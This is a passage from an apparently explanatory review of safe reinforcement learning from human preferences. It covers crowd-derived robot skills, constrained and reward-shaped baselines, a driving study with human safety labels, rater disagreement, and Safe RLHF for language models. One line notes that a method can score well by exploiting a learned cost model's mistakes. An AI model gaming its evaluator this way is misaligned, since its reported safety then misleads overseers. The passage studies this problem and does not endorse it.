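Preferences can also train the high-level policy directly. *PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) uses a high-level policy that sets a subgoal every 7 to 15 steps and a low-level policy that tries to reach it. It fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons between sequences of subgoals and trains the high-level policy with that model. This keeps the high-level reward stable while the low-level policy is still changing.

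Singh and colleagues generate the comparisons with a program that checks whether the robot is close to its final goal, because they consider human feedback impractical at the scale required. The program does not check for wall collisions, though they acknowledge that people might prefer trajectories without them. They suggest adding a safety reward or a separate safety value function. Safe subgoals alone would not be enough, because the low-level policy is rewarded only for reaching a subgoal and could hit a wall on the way.

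## How do the results compare with constrained and reward-shaped training?

Lin and Brown compared their skills with agents that had the true costs, agents that ignored safety, and agents that added a learned reward to the task reward. They used the same six simulated environments as in their reward-combination tests, with equal numbers of answers for every goal in the crowd. Besides Reach and Run, the environments are Circle, where a ball must roll around a point at a chosen speed without crossing two walls, and Ant, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, where a simulated body should move as fast as possible in a chosen direction without breaking a speed limit.

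Each result is an average over three training runs and all of an environment's new tasks. Most of these tasks lie between the crowd's goals. On Ant, for example, the crowd wanted four directions and the tests used 40. HalfCheetah can only run forwards or backwards, and the crowd already wanted both, so it doesn't test new goals.

### The rivals

In offline training, the oracle is CDT, the constrained method that exceeded its budget on most of Haroon and Fleming's tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues designed CDT to avoid using a Lagrange multiplier (*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Offline, a multiplier depends on an estimate of the policy's cost, which is often biased because the logged data comes from other policies. A constant error in estimated reward would be harmless, but a constant error in estimated cost matters because the algorithm compares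 that cost with a fixed budget.

CDT instead learns to imitate logged behaviour. Its network takes in recent states and actions, along with two targets: the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. After each step, the reward earned and the cost incurred are subtracted from these targets. A user can therefore change the cost budget from 20 to 5 without retraining. But CDT also needs the cost of every step during deployment, so a cost function that covers only the logged data isn't enough.

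The two targets can conflict. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains only the safe route, with a reward of 4 and no cost, and the shortcut, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. A request for a reward of 10 at zero cost matches neither. Liu and colleagues add copies of the best trajectory within the cost target, relabelled with the impossible request, so the robot learns to respond with the safe route. On their five tasks, CDT's average cost was 0.72 times the budget with these copies and 1.54 times without them.

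Even with the true costs, CDT doesn't reliably stay within budget. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) reports results for CDT on 38 tasks, with an average cost of 1.06 times the budget on Safety Gymnasium, 1.04 times on BulletGym and 0.80 times on a driving suite. Lin and Brown helped CDT by setting its cost target to zero and taking its reward target from another agent, which had trained online with the true costs. Few people who need an offline method would have such an agent.

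That other agent, the oracle for online training, uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, to maximise the task reward minus a fixed penalty of 10 per violation. This is reward shaping with the true costs. CDT appears only in the offline tests and SAC only in the online ones, so Lin and Brown don't compare constrained training and reward shaping under the same conditions.

The task-only agent uses TD3, the algorithm that trains the high-level policy, but it chooses actions directly and ignores safety. Two other agents use TD3 with a learned reward added to the task reward, giving the two rewards equal weight. One learns this reward from safety-only preferences, which a program generates from the safety penalty alone. The other, reward combination with $\omega=0.5$, learns it from mixed preferences. If the learned rewards have similar scales, any difference in results between these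 two agents should come mainly from the type of preference.

### How to read the scores

To average over environments with different units, Lin and Brown rescale task reward $R$ and the number of violations $C$:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{oracle}}-R_{\text{random}}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C}{C_{\text{task-only}}}.$$

On Circle, random actions earn 19.6, the offline oracle earns 149.8 and Safe-VPL earns 136.9, so Safe-VPL's score is $117.3/130.2=0.90$. The task-only agent ignores the walls and earns 185.5, a score of 1.27, but it commits 63 violations per episode, which counts as a cost of 1.

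A safe agent can earn a reward above 1. Reward combination earned 161.1 on Circle without any violations, so the oracle was some way short of the best safe policy. Matching the oracle therefore doesn't mean that an agent has earned as much as it safely could.

The same cost score can correspond to very different numbers of violations. A cost of 0.1 means about 0.2 violations per episode on Reach, where the task-only agent commits 2.2, and about 70 on HalfCheetah, where the task-only agent commits 696.

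### Offline results

Each cell gives the reward and then the cost.

| Environment | Oracle (CDT) | Task only | Safety-only preferences | Reward combination | Safe-VPL | Safe-CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.00; 0.038 | 1.04; 1 | 0.98; 0.024 | 0.83; 0.101 | 0.98; 0.166 | 0.98; 0.069 |
| Run | 1.00; 0 | 1.00; 1 | 0.99; 0 | 1.00; 0 | 0.95; 0 | 0.97; 0 |
| Circle | 1.00; 0 | 1.27; 1 | 1.04; 0 | 1.09; 0 | 0.90; 0 | 0.91; 0 |
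| Ant | 1.00; 0.002 | 1.23; 1 | 0.98; 0.007 | 0.77; 0.078 | 0.90; 0.001 | 0.76; 0.007 |
| Swimmer | 1.00; 0 | 2.39; 1 | 1.34; 0.014 | 0.83; 0 | 0.88; 0.001 | 0.99; 0.005 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00; 0 | 1.85; 1 | 0.93; 0.014 | 0.44; 0.107 | 0.96; 0.004 | 0.92; 0.018 |
| Average | 1.00; 0.01 | 1.46; 1.00 | 1.04; 0.01 | 0.82; 0.05 | 0.93; 0.03 | 0.92; 0.02 |

The skills prevented nearly all of the task-only agent's violations and kept more than 90% of the oracle's reward. Lin and Brown's slides put the reduction in cost at about 97%, which agrees with the table. Their paper's text gives average costs of 0.01 to 0.02, which is slightly too low for Safe-VPL. In separate runs comparing Safe-VPL with and without the full log, it had a reward of 0.94 and a cost of 0.02, so differences of 0.01 between methods mean little.

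Almost all of Safe-VPL's average cost comes from Reach, where its cost was more than four times the oracle's. Reach places six new hazard regions at random in every episode, while the other five environments have fixed walls or a fixed speed limit. Safe-VPL therefore did worst at avoiding obstacles in places it hasn't seen before, which is the kind of safety a delivery robot would need most. Safe-CPL did better on Reach, but its cost was still nearly twice the oracle's.

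On Run and Circle, reward combination was as safe as the skill methods and earned more reward. Most of its shortfall in average reward comes from HalfCheetah. Over the other five environments it averaged 0.90, compared with 0.92 for each skill method. Safety was its bigger weakness. It committed about 38 violations per episode on Ant and 74 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.6 and 2.7 for Safe-VPL, though its violation counts varied greatly between training runs.

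The skills were also less affected when one goal supplied ten times as many answers as each of the others. This imbalance lowered reward combination's average reward, but Safe-VPL's fell only from 0.94 to 0.92 and Safe-CPL's from 0.92 to 0.91. Their average costs rose slightly, to 0.03 and 0.04. Most of Safe-CPL's increase came from HalfCheetah, where its cost rose from 0.03 to 0.14 and varied widely between runs.

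Of the methods without true costs, safety-only preferences gave the best results. Their lead over Safe-VPL in average reward depends heavily on Swimmer. Without that environment, the averages are 0.98 and 0.94, so using mixed preferences sacrificed fairly little reward. But a designer who hasn't collected answers yet should probably ask about safety separately, since that gave more reward and less cost with simpler training. Skills make more sense for someone who already has mixed answers from a crowd.

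The tests leave out an obvious alternative, which is to filter trajectories with Lin and Brown's pooled reward model. That model gave safe samples higher rewards than unsafe ones, so a designer could use it to discard the lowest-scoring trajectories and train on the new task reward using the rest. This might work well, since Haroon and Fleming's filter met the budget on more tasks than CDT, which had the cost of every step. With an imbalanced crowd, however, it could also discard much of the behaviour that suits minority goals.

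On Reach and Run, safety hardly conflicts with the task, so the task-only agent gained almost nothing from its violations. Lin and Brown chose moderately difficult tasks, on which every method could earn a high reward, to make differences in safety easier to see. The results therefore don't show how well the skills would work on hard tasks.

### Online results

When the agents could collect new experience, the averages were similar:

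| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (SAC with a penalty of 10) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task only | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Safety-only preferences | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Reward combination | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The paper reports average rewards of 0.95 for safety-only preferences and 0.82 for reward combination, but its figures for the six environments average 1.02 and 0.89. More seriously, the unnormalised means and standard deviations for reward combination are identical to the offline ones in four environments, which separate training runs would almost never produce. Some offline results are probably in the online table by mistake, so the online comparison with reward combination is unreliable.

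Safety-only preferences again owe their lead to Swimmer, where they scored 1.52. Over the other five environments, Safe-VPL was ahead, at 0.96 against 0.92.

Online and offline scores are not directly comparable because both reference agents change. On Reach, online training raised Safe-VPL's return from 18.3 to 19.6, but its score fell from 0.98 to 0.91 because the oracle's return rose from 18.8 to 21.8.

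Agents using the skills had a clearer advantage in speed, learning much faster over the first 500,000 steps of online training than agents that started from scratch, including the oracle. Lin and Brown attribute this to the high-level policy only having to combine existing behaviours, while the other agents have to learn how to move.

However, the 500,000 steps don't include the experience used to learn the skills. The agents that produced the log had trained for at least 2 million steps, or 5 million on Ant, and the skills also needed at least 160,000 comparisons. Someone who already has this data and faces many new tasks would save a lot of training. For a single task with a known cost function, training from scratch would need less data. A fairer test of speed would also let the oracle start from the log.

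### Budgets, penalties and coverage

Constrained training lets the user set a limit on acceptable harm, and CDT also lets them change that limit later. A delivery company might allow 0.1 violations per trip in an empty warehouse and none when people are present.

A learned cost function keeps part of this advantage. Li and colleagues' PbCRL came close to an oracle with the true costs on several tasks, but its budget depends on the safety labels people give. A stricter budget would require new labels, because the old ones show only whether each trajectory met the old standard.

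Crowd skills have no such setting. They are designed for zero violations, so a user can't choose to accept a rare minor violation for a large gain. Changing the regularisation weight $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ makes the high-level policy more or less cautious, but a given weight doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm.

Reward shaping depends on the size of the penalty, and values above Lin and Brown's $K=10$ harmed exploration. Their online results give a rough idea of how large the penalty had to be. The next table extends the earlier HalfCheetah calculation to three more environments. Each ratio is the task-only agent's extra reward divided by its extra violations, both relative to the SAC oracle.

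| Environment | Extra reward | Extra violations | Gain per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 273 | 523 | 0.5 |
| Circle | 37 | 66 | 0.6 |
| Swimmer | 27.5 | 21.9 | 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,439 | 981 | 5.5 |

If a designer tuned the penalty on Ant and chose 2, the same penalty would fail on HalfCheetah. On Ant, the task-only policy scores $2{,}590-2\times523=1{,}544$ after penalties, well below the safe policy's 2,317. On HalfCheetah, the task-only policy scores about 6,280 and the safe one 2,806, so training would favour speeding. Even a penalty slightly above 5.5, the average gain per violation on HalfCheetah, might not be enough there, because the most profitable violations gain more than the average. The penalty of 10 worked in all four environments, but it was about 19 times the average gain on Ant and less than twice the average gain on HalfCheetah.

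Someone who uses crowd skills for a new task doesn't have to choose a penalty or a budget, but the agent can only do what the skills allow. On Circle, agents that chose their own actions earned more than either skill method and had no violations. On Ant, Safe-CPL reached only 76% of the oracle's reward.

The new task must also have the same safety rules as the crowd's tasks. If the delivery robot's crowd never saw a wet floor, the robot may not slow down on one. If the building's owner fences off a danger, the robot may keep taking a detour that is no longer needed. Lin and Brown list limited coverage and different hidden objectives as limitations of the method. They suggest collecting preferences from more people and selecting those whose goals are close to the new task.

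### Tuning when the costs are hidden

Methods that learn without costs still have settings that someone must choose. Lin and Brown tried four weights for the behaviour-cloning term in each environment and used a different setting for implicit Q-learning on Reach than elsewhere. They don't state which measure they used to make these choices. If they used the true cost, the results overstate how well the methods would work for a user who can't see that cost.

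Choosing by task reward alone would avoid this problem but could select unsafe policies. In the extreme case, choosing the method with the highest average reward in the offline table would select the task-only agent. Task reward tends to favour low values of both $\omega$ and $\beta_{\text{reg}}$, but the risk is greater for $\omega$ because a low value removes most of the protection.

A modest number of safety labels would help. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a policy's episodes are unsafe, a user needs 299 independent episodes without a violation, because $0.99^{299}\approx0.05$. Testing four settings with the same overall confidence takes 437 episodes for each, or about 1,750 in total. That is far fewer than 160,000 comparisons, although each label covers a whole episode. The user would also have to run policies that may be unsafe, which is acceptable in a simulator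 but not in an occupied building.

Those labels would be a separate safety signal, so the whole process would no longer rely on mixed preferences alone. Lin and Brown suggest asking people for additional preferences to evaluate the hidden objective. For most users, collecting a few labels at the end is probably worth the effort to know whether the policy is safe.

### Choosing a method

The guarantees in this table are theoretical and depend on assumptions such as unlimited data or exact optimisation. None of them ensures that a trained policy will be safe in use.

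| Method | What people must supply | Can the user set a budget? | What theory guarantees | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training with true costs | A cost for every step | Yes, and CDT's can change after training | Average cost within budget, if the solution is exact | Someone can write a trustworthy cost function and some harm is tolerable |
| Reward shaping with true costs | A cost for every step and a penalty | Only indirectly, through the penalty | A safe optimum, if a safe policy exists and the penalty is large enough | No violation is acceptable and a simulator is available for testing penalties |
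| Constrained training with a learned cost (PbCRL) | Safety-only preferences and binary safety labels | Through the labels | A local optimum under the learned constraint | People can judge safety separately and the agent can practise |
| Reward shaping with safety-only preferences | Safety-only preferences | No | Safe trajectories rank above unsafe ones | The designer can ask about safety separately and has many tasks with the same hazards |
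| Direct policy training (PreSa) | Task preferences and binary safety labels | Through the labels | Similar label accuracy on new segments from the same source | The task has no written reward either |
| Filtering and imitation | Clip comparisons and 200 trajectory labels | Through the labels | A limit on the unsafe share of the training data, with at most a 10% chance of wrongly certifying it | Training must be offline and the log already contains good, safe behaviour |
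| Reward combination | Mixed preferences | No | Safe trajectories rank above unsafe ones, if everyone's penalty is large enough | The crowd's goals are balanced and someone can test the weight |
| Crowd skills (Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL) | Mixed preferences grouped by person, and varied logged behaviour | No | No violations, if every skill is optimal from every state it may face | Mixed preferences already exist and many new tasks lie within the skills' range |

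## Do real people's preferences carry a usable safety signal?

In Lin and Brown's robotics experiments, every simulated person answers by a formula that contains the same safety penalty. The results show that skills can carry a shared rule over to new tasks when one exists. They don't show whether real people share such a rule, which Lin and Brown call an open empirical question. Much of the other evidence has the same weakness, because programs with access to the true cost supplied the labels for RLSF, PbCRL's control experiments and certified safety curation. Only a few of these studies used real people. Gong and colleagues used them to train and judge driving policies, Hussonnois and colleagues used them in one experiment, and Low and colleagues had one person label falls.

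People's preferences also differ from those the formulas compute. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots while the interface displayed each clip's true return as a tiebreaker. For some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower return, because a clip that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Such answers may well contain information that the written reward lacks, but a method's success with computed labels doesn't show that it can use that information.

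### How many answers, and how clean?

Lin and Brown's main experiments need 160,000 comparisons for a crowd with two goals and 320,000 for one with four. In the driving study described below, a person took about 7.9 seconds to compare two short clips and judge their safety. At that pace, the comparisons would take 350 to 700 hours in total.

The work is easy to divide because each group needs only 16 answers from one person. If 10,000 to 20,000 people answered one group each, they would spend about two minutes apiece. A hundred people could do the same work in 3.5 to 7 hours each, but the data would reflect only a hundred people's views of what is dangerous.

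Lin and Brown tested the effect of mistakes by flipping answers at random. As the share of flipped answers rose, the skills became less safe, while task reward hardly changed. They suggest that task reward held steady because the skills were still varied enough to combine. Another likely reason is that the high-level policy trains on the correct task reward, so it can work around a skill that does the task badly. It receives no signal, however, about a skill that has become unsafe.

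Random flips also limit the penalty that a model can learn. When everyone would rank a safe and an unsafe clip the same way, error-free answers put no limit on the gap between the clips' scores. If 10% of answers are flipped, the best-fitting gap for that pair is $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$, however severe the violation. If 30% are flipped, it is 0.85.

Error rates of this size are realistic. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites a study in which people's answers contradicted the true reward 12% to 37% of the time. Collecting more answers averages out independent mistakes, but it doesn't help if a hazard is hard to see and everyone misses it.

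Lin and Brown also tested whether the method copes with more goals by adding simulated people with different target speeds or directions. Performance fell modestly, and the agent remained far safer than one trained only on the task reward. But every added person had the same safety penalty, so the test did not cover differing views on safety.

### Learning from a driver in a simulator

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test with human feedback. Its method, DROPJ, trains an agent to drive a video-game car along a randomly generated track and stay off the grass. A harder version adds potholes and other cars. The agent sees only images and never receives the game's reward, which the researchers use for evaluation.

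DROPJ has four steps:

1. It trains a *world model*, a learned simulator, on 600 recorded episodes (800 with other cars). One network compresses each image into a short vector, and another predicts the next vector from the driver's action and a memory of earlier steps.
2. A person drives inside this simulator with the arrow keys and deliberately visits unsafe states. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each were enough for the basic game, and the harder versions used 60.
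3. The person watches pairs of 20-step clips from those drives and says whether each clip is safe. If both are, they also say which is better. These answers train a reward model.
4. The car plans by *model predictive control*. It simulates 15 candidate sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest learned reward, carries out its first four actions and plans again.

The car causes no accidents while it learns, because all its practice takes place in the simulator. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward drove on grass for about 50,000 steps during training. But the world model can only show hazards that its recordings contain, so someone must already have recorded past failures or staged safe versions of them. The researchers made these recordings by playing the game themselves.

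In the terms used so far, DROPJ collects binary safety labels along with task preferences, so it has a separate safety signal. It combines them into a target probability $\mu$ that the first clip is better, and fits the Bradley-Terry model to that target:

| The person's answer | Target $\mu$ | Best-fitting gap in scores for that pair |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 | Unlimited |
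| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 | $\log 3\approx1.1$ |
| Both are safe and equally good | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither is safe | 0.5 | 0 |

The targets are reversed when the second clip is better. In the harder game, the person names the most severe hazard in either clip, and each type of hazard has its own weight, which replaces the 1.

The answers in the last row of the table don't reflect severity. A car that clips the grass for one step counts as just as bad as a car that stays on it throughout. If all 15 candidate plans lead onto the grass, the planner can't use these answers to pick the plan that spends the least time there.

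### Results with and without safety answers

The basic game took 500 comparisons, the version with potholes 1,000, and the version with potholes and cars 1,500. Safety questions added little work, since the 500 comparisons took about 66 minutes with them and 59 minutes without. Kazantzidis and colleagues don't give a total number of participants, but mention an original labeller and a second one.

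The car trained with the safety answers spent significantly fewer steps on the grass than the car trained on plain preferences ($p=0.0036$, or 0.0215 when the plain version allowed ties). It slowed down for bends that the other cars took too fast. It also earned less reward than the car trained on plain preferences with ties ($p=0.0058$). A car trained on the second labeller's answers never touched the grass in its test episodes and had an average return of 2,086, compared with about 2,800 for the agent with the true reward.

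The $p$-values compare ten test episodes from the best model of each type, so they give little evidence of how results would vary between labellers or training runs. The researchers also considered the grass rate when choosing the best models, which a user without a cost function might not be able to do.

The comparison with ties suggests where the improvement came from. In that version, the labeller already preferred every clip on the road to every clip on the grass, so the plain answers contained the same safety information. The safety questions changed only the targets for pairs in which both clips were safe, from 1 to 0.75. The car became safer because training put less emphasis on the task, which was possible only because the labels distinguished these pairs from the others.

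With potholes but no other cars, this lower task weight improved both safety and return, since the car got stuck less often. With other cars as well, the advantage disappeared. The car hit other vehicles less often but drove over more grass and potholes. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore went back to a task weight of 1 and tried lowering the weights of individual hazards:

| Weight lowered from 1 to 0.98 | Steps on grass | Potholes hit | Cars hit |
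|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | More | Very few | None |
| Potholes | Slightly fewer | More | Slightly more |
| Other cars | Fewer | Slightly more | More |
| Potholes and other cars | Almost none | More | More |

Even a change of 0.02 reduces the best-fitting gap for a pair from unlimited to $\log(0.98/0.02)\approx3.9$. The hazards also interact. When the car avoids other vehicles less strongly, collisions push it into potholes, and when it avoids potholes less strongly, other vehicles hit it while it is stuck. The designer therefore has to tune several weights together, much like penalties in reward shaping, and needs crash counts to do it.

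The learned reward also depends on appearance. The car still drove adequately when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but it drove much worse when they changed both, probably because the model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger.

### What the DROPJ theorem proves

Kazantzidis and colleagues state a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. Their proof uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in the two clips' scores. This gradient has size $|p-\mu|$, where $p$ is the model's probability that the first clip is better and $\mu$ is the training label. When the model rates the clips equally ($p=0.5$), the gradient is 0.5 if only the first clip is safe and 0.25 if both are safe and the first is better, so it is twice as large when the preference is based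 on safety.

This result applies to one pair at one moment in training, but the theorem is worded much more broadly. Once the model gives the safe clip a probability of 0.9, the push falls to 0.1. The total push also depends on how many pairs of each kind the data contains. The proof doesn't show that the learned penalty for grass exceeds the learned reward for a shortcut, and it doesn't cover errors in the world model or hazards that appear in no clip. In the test with potholes and other cars, the lower task weight gave safety answers the larger push that the proof describes, but the car still drove over more grass and more potholes.

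The targets give a better reason than the theorem to expect safer behaviour. The best-fitting reward gap is 1.1 between two safe clips, but has no upper limit between a safe clip and an unsafe one. If the model can recognise the hazard and trains for long enough, safety should usually outweigh the task, although this doesn't guarantee that any particular plan will be safe.

### Do people agree about safety?

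The two DROPJ labellers agreed closely when at least one clip was unsafe. Of 600 comparisons, both answered 293 of this kind and disagreed on six (2%). When both clips were safe, they disagreed on 22 of 97 (23%). This matches Lin and Brown's assumption that people share views on danger but vary in their tastes.

However, the 2% disagreement rate leaves out the hard cases. Both labellers skipped 172 comparisons, often because the simulator had produced a garbled image or the answer was debatable. In another 32 comparisons involving an unsafe clip, one person answered and the other skipped. If we count those as disagreements, the rate is 38 out of 325, or 12%. Mistakes about unsafe clips also matter more than mistakes about safe ones. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about safe clips, the car still stayed off the grass almost entirely. When they corrupted answers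 about unsafe clips, its behaviour broke down once the share passed 15%.

Grass is also an easy hazard to agree on, because anyone can see it. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied a much vaguer kind of safety in *DICES Dataset*. They had 123 people rate the same 350 chatbot conversations for harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority's verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the expert saw a danger, and in 4% only the majority did.

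These conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot, so they probably contain more borderline cases than everyday use, but they show what can happen when people need specialist knowledge to recognise a hazard. If the experts were right, a model trained on the majority's verdicts would learn that many dangerous conversations are safe, and adding more raters would make it more confident in that error.

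### Reliable raters and lonely ones

One response is to give more weight to accurate raters. The idea goes back to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as estimating the true labels and each rater's error rate together. Chhan and colleagues apply a simpler version to preferences. It can identify accurate raters without knowing the correct answers, because they tend to agree with one another.

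Suppose people make mistakes independently. Two people who are each wrong 10% of the time agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of comparisons. Someone wrong 10% of the time agrees with someone wrong 40% of the time on 58%, and two people who are each wrong 40% of the time agree on 52%. The method calculates how strongly each pair of people's answers vary together, then uses the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix to weight each person's vote.

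In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, the weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority about 90% of the time, usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when people's error rates varied more. The method assumes that most of the crowd wants the same thing and that everyone answers every question. Neither is true of Lin and Brown's crowd, which is split evenly among two or four goals and whose members would in practice mostly see different clips. A designer could still use the method on questions that are only about safety.

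But safety is also where the weighting could do the most harm. If two people in a crowd of 15 know that a floor is slippery and the other 13 don't, those two will keep disagreeing with everyone else on clips of that floor, just as careless raters would, and the method may reduce their weight.

Chhan and colleagues show that the same weights that can silence a minority can also reveal one. They simulated 11 people who wanted a robot to run forwards and four who wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the weights separated the two groups. Once the robot did both well, people's answers no longer conflicted and the groups became indistinguishable. A designer who identifies such a minority still has to find out what it objects to. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from error. One option is to ask for a reason and a confidence level with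 every answer, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) did in a study of preferences about self-driving cars.

### When tolerances differ

When people accept different amounts of harm, the only budget they all share is that of the most tolerant person, so adding people can loosen the shared budget but never tighten it. If 2% of people would accept driving the delivery robot through a space where others are working, a random group of ten has an 82% chance of including none of them, and a group of 100 has a 13% chance. Lin and Brown acknowledge that larger crowds are more likely to include people with inconsistent safety standards, but their crowd-size test left this out.

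Learning separate skills could make this worse. If the encoder gives the tolerant minority its own latent value, the skill for that value will use the shortcut. The high-level policy is trained only on the task reward, so training will favor that skill. A pooled reward model would at least follow the majority's preference.

The DROPJ labellers show a mild case of this. The second labeller treated most clips at the very edge of the road as safe, while the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them. The car trained on the second labeller's answers drove close to the edge slightly more often but stayed off the grass. If labellers' tolerances differed widely, someone would have to decide whose standard applies, since comparisons alone can't determine that.

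### Checking safety without the true cost

Lin and Brown suggest collecting extra preferences for evaluation. These can show that one policy is safer than another, but both may be dangerous. To find out whether a policy is safe enough, people have to label whole episodes as safe or unsafe, and their mistakes affect the result.

As calculated earlier, 299 random episodes without a violation show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes are unsafe. If raters notice only 70% of unsafe episodes, 299 clean labels show only that fewer than about 1.4% are unsafe. If they notice only 10%, because the danger is excessive force or something else that doesn't show on video, the limit rises to 10%.

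Several raters per episode can help, depending on how the designer combines their answers. Suppose each of three raters independently misses 30% of unsafe episodes and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones:

| Rule for calling an episode unsafe | Unsafe episodes missed | Safe episodes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 30% | 5% |
| At least two of three | 22% | 0.7% |
| Any of three | 2.7% | 14% |

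A majority vote mostly prevents false alarms. For a safety check, it makes more sense to let any one rater flag an episode and have an expert review it. Raters who didn't supply the training labels are preferable because they are less likely to share the labelers' blind spots.

Asking people how safe they feel is easier, but it measures perceived safety rather than actual safety. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 44 people completed a questionnaire on perceived safety after a virtual reality task. Someone can feel safe beside a robot whose rare failures they have never seen. For hazards that people can't see, a sensor is a better check than any number of raters, although whoever chooses the sensor and the limit on its readings is writing part of the cost function by hand.

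## Does the approach work for language models?

For language models, there is more evidence from real people. The best-known method, Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), used paid annotators from the start. The setting is also simpler in one way, because each episode has only one step. The state is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole response $y$, so nobody has to work out which step of a long trajectory was unsafe.

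### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) ask annotators about safety and helpfulness separately. An annotator checks each response against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and labels it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The annotator then ranks pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

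The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R(x,y)$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model $C(x,y)$, using the same two losses as the learned cost functions for robots. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E[C(x,y)]\le d,$$

with an extra penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The budget $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

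The approach does not require a formula for harm, but annotators still have to judge safety separately from task performance, and preparing them to do this took effort. Dai and colleagues kept only 70 of about 200 candidate annotators after a test, and they wrote two guides because annotators could find it hard to separate the two qualities.

Safe RLHF fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, over three rounds. In each round, annotators judged three to six responses per prompt from the current model, and the researchers refitted the reward and cost models and trained the model again. From the second round, they also attacked the model with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and added the successful ones to the data. Over the three rounds, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score fitted to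 pairwise wins, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new prompts, so they don't measure the effect of the constraint alone.

In a narrower test, Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with reward shaping, using seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than Safe RLHF.

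Dai and colleagues also tested conventional training on mixed preferences. Annotators gave a single overall preference for the first-round responses, and a model was trained on those preferences. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. This is discouraging for methods meant to find a safety signal in mixed preferences, although the test used a single reward model, which is not designed to separate people's goals.

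Agreement between annotators was 61.65% for overall preferences, 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. These annotators agreed slightly less about safety than about helpfulness, contrary to what Lin and Brown's assumption would suggest. Pairs of harmless responses may partly explain this, since there is little basis for calling either one safer.

A version of the cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched human safety labels 86% of the time and human harmlessness rankings 70%. Researchers still test methods using a cost model from this project in place of human judgement, as in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A method can do well on such a test partly by exploiting the cost model's mistakes.

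### What an average hides

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but they limited the average cost instead because the per-response rule was hard to enforce. Peng, Guo and colleagues call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Harmless responses have negative learned costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. For example, nine harmless answers with a cost of −6 and one very harmful answer with a cost of 20 average −3.4, which satisfies even the stricter average limit of −3.

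The harmful answers may also cluster in one area. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue that a single safety score can produce a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. Their method sets a separate safety margin for each category. Another recent method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

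Averaging over training rounds causes a different problem for language models, because a developer releases only one model, usually the last. The delivery robot's multiplier kept oscillating, so its policies had the right cost on average, but no single round's policy did. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a method with a proof that the last model converges.

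A simple game shows why such "optimistic" updates help. One player picks $x$ to minimise $xy$, and the other picks $y$ to maximise it, so the solution is $x=y=0$. If both take ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral outwards, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from the solution as when they started. If each step instead uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, the distance shrinks to less than 1% of its starting value over the same number of steps. In safe training, the two players are the policy and the multiplier.

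### Testing the model before release

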